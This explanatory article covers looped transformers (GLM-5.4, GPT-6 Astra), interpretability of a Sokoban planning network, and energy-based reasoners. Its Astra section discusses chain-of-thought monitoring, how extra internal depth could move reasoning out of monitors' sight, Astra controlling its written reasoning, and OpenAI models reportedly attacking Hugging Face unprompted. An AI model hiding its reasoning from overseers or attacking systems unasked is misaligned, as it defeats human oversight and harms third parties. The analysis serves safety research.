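The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, on November 23, 2026. Maier (2026) describes the design in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, based on Z.ai's own post. The first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once. Each token goes through 106 layer applications (26 + 2 × 28 + 24), although the model stores the parameters of only 78 layers.

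Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by adding a loop to the GLM-5 base model and training it further. It started from an existing model because looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary models with the same training budget. But layers 27 to 54 had been trained to run only once. When a second pass simply replaced the latent state, the numbers in the state grew, and later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Z.ai fixed this with a learned gate that sets how much of each update to add to the state for each token and pass. After training, the gate added only part of the first pass's update, with a larger part for harder tokens, and all of the second pass's update.

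Looping also normally takes more memory, because a transformer caches results from earlier tokens for later tokens to use, and each pass needs its own cache. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses the cache entries that the first pass selected and stores its own results for only the latest 128 tokens.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter looped model from July 2026, suggests that these choices may not suit every design. It runs all of its 22 layers twice. According to the machine learning writer Raschka, its developers found that sharing a cache between passes made the model worse. They also got better results by training from scratch than by converting an existing model, as Z.ai did. The two models differ so much in size and design that each choice may be right for its own model.

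Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Mini three days before GLM-5.4. The company says the model runs its middle layers three times for every token (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). It credits this with helping the model "reach the right answer with fewer tokens".

### How much looping helps

To test the loop, Z.ai compared two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, one looped and one not. They had the same number of parameters, and both wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives their scores in percent.

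| Test | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The looped version was better on all five tests. But it used about 10% more computation in training, which may account for some of the difference, and it uses more computation on every token. An ordinary model with extra layers might have improved too.

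Raschka describes a fairer comparison from *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper. Its researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the layers narrower to compensate. They added parameters elsewhere so that the looped and ordinary models had about the same computation per token, parameter count and cache size. *SMELT* estimates that the looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. This saving is useful but much smaller than the gain Z.ai claims for GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai announced the model without benchmark scores to support that claim.

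### Extra depth, not iteration until done

GLM-5.4 makes two passes through its looped layers, whether a problem is easy or hard. A stack of 106 layers in which 28 pairs share their parameters would produce the same output.

| Model | Layers that loop | Passes | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | all 22 | 2 | 44 |
| GLM-5.4 | 28 of 78 | 2 | 106 |
| Huginn with 32 loops | 4 of 8 | 32 | 132 |
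| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | all 48 | 4 | 192 |

GLM-5.4 has over 200 times as many parameters as Huginn but applies fewer layers to each token. Ouro has a learned rule for stopping early, but Raschka notes that the released code computes all four passes before it selects an output, so in practice Ouro also does a fixed amount of work.

There is also no particular reason to expect GLM-5.4's state to settle. Unlike the maze networks trained with progressive loss, it always makes the same number of passes, so each pass can learn its own function, and the gate's behaviour suggests that this happened. This training does not reward reaching a state that a third pass would leave unchanged.

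Z.ai plans to let harder tokens take more passes, so the number of passes would depend on the problem, though a low maximum would still limit it. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that Raschka describes, a small router sends each token through the shared layers one, two or three times.

Written reasoning is the part of these models that can continue until a problem is solved. GLM-5.4 sometimes reasons for too long. Z.ai acknowledges that it tends towards "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction that improve accuracy but make the model slower and more expensive to run.

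### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The dispute began on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An anonymous source had told the news site that Astra uses recurrent depth. Looping would let the model reason more internally and write down less of its reasoning.

Written reasoning is useful for safety because developers can check it for signs of unwanted actions, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Wildeford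 called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless".

Other researchers reacted even more strongly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Neuralese is reasoning in an internal form that people cannot read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

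Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and becoming less reliable, but said the reasons do not depend on changes in architecture.

Pachocki's reply neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra does some looping.

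Pachocki's figure implies a limit on how many consecutive steps Astra can take before it has to write something, whether or not the model reuses layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the number), Astra could apply up to 200 layers per token. These might be 200 separate layers, 100 layers run twice or 20 layers run ten times, and the maximum number of consecutive steps would be the same. That is far fewer than the 4,100 layers Huginn applies in its longest runs.

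### Why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model read Astra's written reasoning and answered questions about what it had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model was less accurate with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. When Astra wrote more, the difference mostly disappeared, though it remained in a few tests.

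The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's November system card, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over the form and content of its written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The company is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain this increase. It reports that the control grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. The architecture presumably stayed the same during that stage, though it could still affect what the model learned. OpenAI's statement is only about control, so it doesn't rule out that looping made the reasoning shorter.

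Raschka argues instead that the reasoning is shorter because more capable models make fewer mistakes and need fewer written steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, but Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Raschka also notes that written reasoning was never guaranteed to describe everything that happens inside a model.

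This shows that reasoning can get shorter without looping, but looping could still contribute. In Z.ai's comparison, the looped model wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens, mostly because its reasoning was shorter. Z.ai suggests that some of the reasoning had moved into the loop, which is what the critics fear. But the looped model was also more accurate, so Raschka's explanation also fits these results. A better test would compare the written reasoning of a looped model and an equally accurate ordinary model.

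### How much computation can go unwritten

Looping lets a model perform more sequential steps before it has to write a token, but the limit is still fixed. In a standard transformer, a token can use an internal result from an earlier token only in layers after the one that produced it. A result from layer 50, for example, can enter the next token's calculation only at layer 51 or above. A chain of dependent steps therefore runs out of layers, however many tokens it spans, and the model can continue it only by writing a token and processing that token from the first layer. In GLM-5.4, the loop raises the limit from 78 layer applications to 106, an increase of 36%.

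The benefit of those 28 extra applications depends on the task. If each step needs one layer, the model can do 28 more steps. But for finding paths in diagrams, Merrill and Sabharwal's figures imply that two more layers are enough to double the number of dots. At that rate, 28 more layers would allow about 16,000 times as many dots, though training might not find parameters that achieve this. By the same reasoning, even a twofold difference in depth could matter a great deal for Astra on some tasks.

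Factors other than depth also affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with no written reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold.

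An outside study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, found that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 benchmarks without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. The benchmarks were too easy to show where Astra fails. To estimate its time horizon, the researchers added 10 hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them, so the estimate is rough.

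If OpenAI's models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold increase over much more recent models. Astra may have learned to do more in each layer, or to recognize an answer that earlier models had to work out. Pachocki's figure therefore limits how many steps Astra can take in a row without writing them down, but not how difficult a task it can complete in those steps.

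A model could avoid the limit by passing its latent state directly from one token to the next. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, an August 2026 paper described by Raschka, does this by including the previous token's final state in the input for the next token. Unwritten calculations can then grow longer with every token. In a 1-billion-parameter base model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. Astra probably doesn't work this way, because its depth would then grow with the length of the text and soon exceed twice GPT-4's.

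The extra computation also discourages companies from using many passes. Running a layer again takes about as much computation as running a new one, and Nanbeige's developers decided that the small gain from a third pass did not justify it. Companies could start using more passes if models learn to apply them only to the tokens that need them.

It is still unknown how many of Astra's layers loop, if any, or whether the number of passes varies between tokens. GLM-5.4 may be easier to study, because Z.ai plans to release its weights after further safety work. Researchers could then remove the second pass or add a third and see which answers change and whether the written reasoning gets longer or shorter.

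## The Sokoban network: extra thinking time and a plan inside

Researchers have studied the inner workings of a much smaller recurrent-depth network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has about 1.3 million parameters and learned from rewards alone, without a built-in planning algorithm or solved levels to copy. It solves more levels when it gets extra iterations before its first move. Its latent state contains a plan that researchers can read and change, and they can trace how the network builds much of that plan from its parameters.

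### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner cannot be moved again, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose outer squares are all walls.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the original network by model-free reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The network tried moves, and training made the moves that led to more reward more likely. The method is "model-free" because the researchers gave the network no simulator of the game and no procedure for looking ahead.

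An encoder turns the picture of the level into a grid of numbers, x. The shared block has three convolutional LSTM layers, and the network applies the block three times for every move:

s ← f(f(f(s, x), x), x)

A readout then gives a probability for each of the four directions. The network therefore applies nine layers per move. It keeps its latent state from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation while it plays.

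Finishing a level earns a reward of 10. Putting a box on a target earns 1, and taking one off loses 1. Every move also carries a small penalty, 0.01 in the original study and 0.1 in a later replication, which encourages short solutions.

After a billion training moves, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the recurrent network's performance dropped by only 3.5%.

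To test whether the network could use extra time, the researchers blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level. At each step, it received the same picture and ran three more iterations. This raised performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler LSTM without convolutions did not improve.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They counted a network as planning if it copes with new situations, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra time. Their network met all these conditions, but they left open what it computes in the extra time.

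### When extra time helps

Researchers at FAR AI trained their own copy of the network for two billion moves and released it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps, or 18 extra iterations, raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. The rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. A 2025 paper from the same group reports the same 4.7% gain from ten repeats of the first picture, which is consistent with the gain levelling off after about six steps.

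Comparing the success rate with eight thinking steps and with none at many points in training shows that most of this effect appeared within the first 70 million moves, less than 4% of the way through. It grew a little more until 200 million moves, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network got better at judging when a medium level needs more time.

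Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, but the number of thinking steps needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on the same level. On levels that the network failed without thinking steps but solved with six, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it had none. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing such hasty pushes.

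### Pacing to gain iterations

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which leaves the level unchanged but gives the network three more iterations per move. Each move also reduces the reward by 0.1, so a six-move circle loses 0.6. Finishing a level earns 10, so the detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by about six percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because a player in a locked level keeps losing 0.1 per move until time runs out.

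Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most of them began in the first five moves. When the network got six extra thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

In another experiment, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024, *Pacing Outside the Box*) gave the network N thinking steps whenever it was about to begin a cycle of N moves. 82% of the cycles then disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 moves were the same as those the network would have made after the cycle.

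The best evidence that training encourages the delay comes from networks that could also stand still. The researchers trained several of these, with penalties for standing still that ranged from 0.05 to 0.1, which is also the penalty for a move. Networks with a lower penalty stood still more often, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including steps standing still, stayed about the same. Some walking in circles remained even when the penalty for standing still was low, so a few of the cycles are probably accidents.

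### Reading a plan from the latent state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the network and examined its internals. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition does not require a separate model of the game.

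They trained linear probes to predict whether the player will step onto each square again and, if so, from which direction. The probes also predict whether a box will leave the square and, if so, in which direction. The correct answers come from the network's moves in the rest of the level. Each probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at that square and has just 160 parameters, so it can do little planning itself.

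Probes given the latent state did far better than probes given the picture of the level. Adding the neighbouring squares to the latent-state probes' input barely helped, so the network stores the plan for each square at that square. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing.

In the levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the plan for a box starts as a short route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one. This looks like evaluation, but the pictures don't show what caused the change.

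Bush and colleagues also gave the network five thinking steps on 1,000 levels and read the plan after each of the 15 extra iterations. The plan steadily came closer to the moves the network later made. This shows that the network was converging on a plan, but not necessarily that the plan was improving.

The researchers tested whether the network uses the plan by changing it. They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the network normally solves by the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the latent state at squares on the short route, and added the direction that starts the long route at the appropriate square. The table shows how often the network then took the long route to solve the level. As a control, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

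| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | from the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | from the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The probe's directions worked much more often than random directions at every layer. Random directions sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets.

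These were 25 hand-made levels of each type, each in eight orientations. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, with a more precise way of editing the state. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the state to send a box in a chosen direction worked 49% of the time. This rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success for any that did not obviously trap the box. Edits to the player's route worked much less often, at 7% and 21% on the same two measures.

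The same probe supports the explanation of pacing. At the start of a cycle, the plan scored 51 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, compared with 68 at similar times outside cycles. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60. (A worse plan also has more room to improve, so some of this difference might arise anyway.)

At this stage, the FAR AI researchers concluded that the network has a plan but probably does not search. They define search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, though they said their confidence in this conclusion was low.

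### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

A probe can read a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to study the network's parameters.

Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the level. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. A typical path channel stands for a single direction, such as "box goes down". A high value at a square means a box there will go down. A route is a chain of high values on neighbouring squares.

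Sometimes two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. While the short-term channel for the first push is active, it blocks the short-term channel for the second. Once the first push is over, the block disappears and the long-term channel passes the second push to its short-term channel.

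To test whether the plan is stored in the path channels, the researchers removed everything those channels had carried over from more than one move earlier. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Most of the planning happens in the connections between path channels. These connections are kernels, the weights that a convolutional layer applies to each 3×3 patch of old values. Some kernels copy a "down" value to the next square down, which extends a route forwards from a box. Others copy it to the square above, which extends a route backwards from a target. Another set of kernels makes turns, for example by starting a "right" route at the end of a "down" route. These kernels are weaker, so routes usually go straight until something stops them.

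Taufeeque and colleagues compare these kernels to a transition model, the part of a planning program that specifies which position follows from each move. The kernels reflect how boxes move, but they don't produce a representation of the whole level after a push. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes them as part of a learned transition model.

### One plan from box to target

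Taufeeque and colleagues follow the plan in a level where a box, B, has two equally good routes to a target, T. It can go down and then right, or right and then down. This is a simplified drawing of such a level, with the first of those plans next to it:

```
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
. B . . . .        . ↓ . . . .
. . . . . .        . ↓ . . . .
. . . . . .        . ↓ . . . .
. . . . T .        . → → → T .
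```

The plan develops as follows:

1. **Starting points.** The encoder activates "down" and "right" on squares leading away from the box and on squares leading into the target. The beginnings of both routes are visible by the second iteration.
2. **Extension.** The kernels lengthen these pieces from both ends, by one square per layer, and add turns.
3. **Stopping.** Negative signals at the target and at obstacles keep the routes from running past them.
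4. **Choice.** On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are both active, and each suppresses the other. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly and wins by the end of the sixth iteration, during the network's second move.
5. **The player's route.** To push the box down, the player has to stand above it. The player's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, and a similar process extends a route from the player to the box.
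6. **The move.** Another group of channels picks out the direction on the player's current square and spreads it over the whole grid, where the readout uses it to choose the move.
7. **Clearing up.** After the move, the new picture of the level sends a negative signal to the square just used, which deletes that step from the plan.

The researchers call the process in step 4 winner-takes-all. A small advantage can decide the choice. Suppose, for example, that "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and each iteration raises the larger value and lowers the smaller one by half the difference between them. They become 1.05 and 0.85, then 1.15 and 0.75, then 1.35 and 0.55. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never settled on one.

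The full pattern of this mechanism appears in the weights after 19 million moves, less than 1% of training. Four more networks trained from different random starts also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions.

### Backing out of a dead end

If the network could only extend routes, it would sometimes end up with a dead end. The paper traces how it gets out of one on a 20×20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction, D1, where it could continue straight up or turn. It goes up because the straight kernels are stronger. At D2 it meets a wall and turns, and at D3 it meets another wall and can't continue.

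The wall at D3 produces a strong negative value in the path channel. The kernels that extend routes copy both negative and positive values, so the negative value travels back along the route from D3 towards D2. This weakens the "up" branch at D1 until the other branch, which connects with the route growing from the box, can take over.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative values near D3 positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the intervention at places in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. This kept the plan from fading 85% of the time in the long-term channels but only 49% of the time in the short-term channels, probably because negative values there also serve other functions, such as the suppression between directions.

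### What the network values in a route

A planning program usually has a value function, which scores positions or plans so that the program can pick the best. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in the path channels serve this purpose. They rise and fall as favorable and unfavorable information spreads along a route, and the network chooses the direction with the highest value.

However, these scores do not estimate future reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each move, so a short route earns more than a long one, but the values in the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because it finishes them first.

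The researchers confirmed this by giving the network a head start on two routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, because its last squares lay in a straight line and it reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

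### Could the extra steps just deepen feature extraction?

A simpler explanation than planning is that thinking time helps by making the network effectively deeper. Six thinking steps add 54 layer applications, and a deeper convolutional network can recognize more complicated patterns. It might learn to associate certain layouts with good moves without considering any routes. This could explain the gain in levels solved as well as planning does. It could also explain pacing, because a network that benefits from depth for any reason can gain by delaying.

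The probes and interventions make this less likely but do not exclude it, because a recognized pattern such as "this box goes left" could also be readable in the latent state and influence the next move.

The mechanisms found in 2025 are stronger evidence because they show what the repeated layers do with the extra time. The layers extend routes according to how boxes move, withdraw routes that hit walls, and choose between alternatives that are active at the same time, which is much more specific than recognizing patterns in greater depth. The experiment at D3 shows that the result depends on withdrawing the failed route.

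Still, planning and deep feature extraction can overlap. Everything described above consists of convolutions, so a feed-forward network with enough layers could perform the same computation in one pass. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a feed-forward network trained on Sokoban.

It is also unclear how much each mechanism contributes to the 4.7% gain. Routes grow by one square per layer, so some levels may need extra iterations only because the target is far away, rather than because the network has to back out of a dead end. Researchers could test this by blocking the negative values, or the suppression between directions, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

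### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and some of them seem to matter on harder levels. The network sometimes leaves one box to work on another to save walking, but the researchers also don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason.

The mechanisms found so far plan for each box separately, which leaves out much of what makes Sokoban hard, because a good route for one box can block another. The network solves many levels where this matters, and the 2024 interventions often failed when they would have trapped a box, so the network must have some way of avoiding such traps that the traced routes do not explain.

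The planning also weakens over long distances. The original readout works only on 10×10 levels, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe to test larger ones. On simple zigzag levels, the network succeeded up to 15×15 and failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it got. The values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the latent state by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25. On a 40×40 level, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop while values elsewhere changed chaotically.

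### Why the researchers call it a mesa-optimizer

*Interpreting learned search* states that the network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Taufeeque and colleagues cite its internal planning process and learned value function as evidence. They note that, unlike the training reward, the learned values ignore route length, but that the difference is harmless here. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk about this work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious and refer to "sort of a value function".

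The network meets part of the group's own 2024 definition of search, since it generates several partial plans and selects among them. It is less clear whether it evaluates their outcomes. The negative value from a wall carries information about where a route leads, but the network also chose a 13-square route over a seven-square one because of how straight its last squares were, which has little to do with how good the outcome is.

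When the researchers forced the network into a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This suggests that the network has something like a goal, but such recovery does not require a stored objective, and neither does the maze networks' recovery from a corrupted state. Kernels that start routes at every target and extend them towards boxes would also rebuild a good plan, even if the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets were represented nowhere else in the network.

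## Networks whose iterations minimize a known objective

Researchers had to infer the Sokoban network's objective, if it has one, from its weights and activity, but they can write down the objective for two other kinds of network. The first kind computes a score for each candidate answer and changes the answer to lower the score. The second kind is a transformer that fits a small model to examples in its input, although nobody programmed it to.

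### Descending a learned energy

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, train a network that does not output an answer. It takes a problem x and a candidate answer y and outputs a single number, the energy E(x, y). To solve a problem, the program starts from a random y and repeats

y ← y − λ ∇E(x, y)

Here ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to the candidate answer y, and λ is the step size. The update is gradient descent on y, with the network's parameters held fixed. The latent state is y itself, and the fixed points are where ∇E is zero. The program stops when the energy no longer changes.

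Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 and the network has learned the energy (y − 5)². Starting from y = 1 with λ = 0.25, the answer moves to 3, then 4, then 4.5, approaching 5. If the network had instead learned (y − 5.2)², the same procedure would approach 5.2, and more steps would not correct the error.

Nobody specifies the energy of any answer in training. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Start from a random candidate or from the stored result of an earlier run on the same problem.
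2. Take five descent steps.
3. Compute the squared error between the result and the correct answer.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the descent ends closer to the correct answer.
5. Store the result for later use.

Starting from stored results trains the network on states it would reach only after many steps, much as progressive loss does for the maze networks. On a shortest-path task, this lowered the error from 0.0491 to 0.0287. Step 4 is computationally demanding because it requires the gradient of a process that already uses gradients. Backpropagating through only the last descent step cut memory use by about two thirds without raising the error.

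### Harder problems and more steps

Du and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. For the three graph tasks, they trained on graphs of up to 10 nodes and tested on graphs of 15. The other three tasks were adding lists of 400 numbers, filling in missing matrix entries and inverting matrices. Their harder versions used larger numbers or matrices for which small errors matter more. The table gives the mean squared error, and the last column shows the lowest error among four other methods, including a recurrent network.

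| Task | Energy, training difficulty | Energy, harder | Best other method, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying edge values | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.3113 |
| Finding connected nodes | 0.1424 | 0.2171 | 0.2766 |
| Shortest paths | 0.0274 | 0.0464 | 0.1083 |
| Addition | 0.0003 | 0.0021 | 0.1577 |
| Matrix completion | 0.0183 | 0.2074 | 0.2102 |
| Matrix inversion | 0.0108 | 0.2083 | 0.2123 |

The energy method did best on every task, but on the harder matrix problems its lead was tiny and its error was more than ten times its error at the training difficulty.

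Extra steps helped most on harder problems. On shortest paths, the network handled graphs of 30 nodes when it ran for more than its five training steps, while the recurrent network did not. In a test on noisy images, 30 steps improved the result at one noise level beyond the training range, and up to 100 steps helped at a higher one. Some of this improvement depended on the researchers tuning the step size at test time, and harder problems needed smaller step sizes.

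Du and colleagues argue that energies should generalize well because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For a logic puzzle, a small network could count the broken rules, while a network that outputs the solution directly might have to be enormous. But an energy that is easy to compute can still be hard to minimize. The count of broken rules may have many local minima that are not solutions, where gradient descent can get stuck.

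The method also gains little on problems with short answers, and it struggles when answers are discrete, as in Sudoku.

### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, applied the same idea to language models of up to 800 million parameters. The model starts with random probabilities for the next token as its candidate answer and improves them by descending the energy. Training compares the final probabilities with the actual next token and backpropagates through the whole descent.

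As with EqR, extra computation can go into more steps or more attempts. Here the program keeps the attempt with the lowest energy. On a bracket-matching test, more steps improved perplexity by 7.2%, and combining more steps with more attempts improved it by 18.7%. Almost all of this gain disappeared when training used a fixed step size instead of a random one. The random step size seems to serve the same purpose as random loop counts in other models.

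Extra computation improved performance by up to 29% across four datasets unlike the training text. An ordinary transformer could not improve on this measure because it makes only one pass per token, so a looped transformer would have been a more informative comparison.

The energy may be a weak guide for choosing among candidates on ordinary text. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) generated eight candidates with a small Energy-Based Transformer and chose the one with the lowest energy. This lowered perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02%, while averaging the candidates lowered it by 0.09%. The result is not directly comparable with that of Gladstone and colleagues, because the 2026 test chose a candidate by its total energy over many tokens, whereas they choose separately for each token. They report larger gains on unfamiliar text.

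### Energy-Based Reasoners

A follow-up, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, November 2026), applies energy descent to a latent state instead of the answer, which lets the method handle discrete puzzles. Its 1.8-million-parameter network solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single run and 99.9% when it chose the lowest-energy result from five runs. On Maze-Hard, the scores were 87.4% and 88.3%. Sudoku accuracy kept rising beyond the four iterations used in training, but by shrinking amounts.

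At similar accuracy on Sudoku, the network used up to 345 times less computation than EqR. Much of this saving comes from running the network 8 times per puzzle instead of 128. Stopping each run when the slope of the energy becomes small also cut computation by a factor of 10.8.

Chen and colleagues also train the residual to indicate whether the answer is right. An extra term in the loss rewards a small residual when the answer is correct and penalizes it when the answer is wrong. FPRM, by contrast, settled on wrong answers as well as right ones. The table shows the results when Chen and colleagues changed one part of their design.

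| Version | Sudoku-Extreme, one run (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 98.96 |
| Fixed step size in training | 97.59 |
| Learned stopping output instead of the residual term | 92.42 |
| Learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05 |
| No residual term | 45.32 |

Energy descent matters in this design, but removing the residual term hurt performance even more. The 60% also understates what a learned update can achieve, since TRM uses one and solves 87.4%, though with a larger network and a training procedure designed for it.

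Some runs still settle at energy minima that give wrong answers. Correct runs usually end at lower energies, so choosing the run with the lowest energy was more accurate than choosing the one that had settled most completely, and nearly as accurate as always picking the best available answer.

For puzzles with several solutions, training has to avoid raising the energy of valid answers. On an 8×8 board with some queens already placed, the basic version found a valid arrangement 65% of the time. This rose to 100% when Chen and colleagues ran two attempts per puzzle in training and compared the better one with the closest known solution.

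### Designed search and learned objectives

In all these systems, the designers specify the optimization procedure, and the network learns the objective through training. The program would carry out gradient descent even with an untrained network, but the energy it minimized would be meaningless. These systems therefore show that training can produce an objective for a search to follow, and that this objective can be wrong in places, but they do not show that training can produce a search procedure by itself.

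The objective is also easy to identify because the network outputs the energy. By contrast, *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) starts with transformer layers with shared weights and rewrites their existing update as energy descent.

People can also combine learned energies into objectives that no network was trained on as a whole. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) adds several energies together to solve problems larger than those in training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns only whether a single row of a chessboard holds exactly one queen. Adding its energies for the rows, columns and diagonals gives an objective for the whole board.

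### A gradient step inside an attention layer

In the second case, the network also learns the optimization procedure during training. Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in their input, even though their parameters do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning and study it with simple problems in which the input lists pairs of numbers that follow a rule y = wx, then gives a new x, and the network must predict y. Since w differs from one list to the next, the network has to infer it from the pairs.

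One way to do this is gradient descent on the squared error,

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

With step size η, each step is

w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

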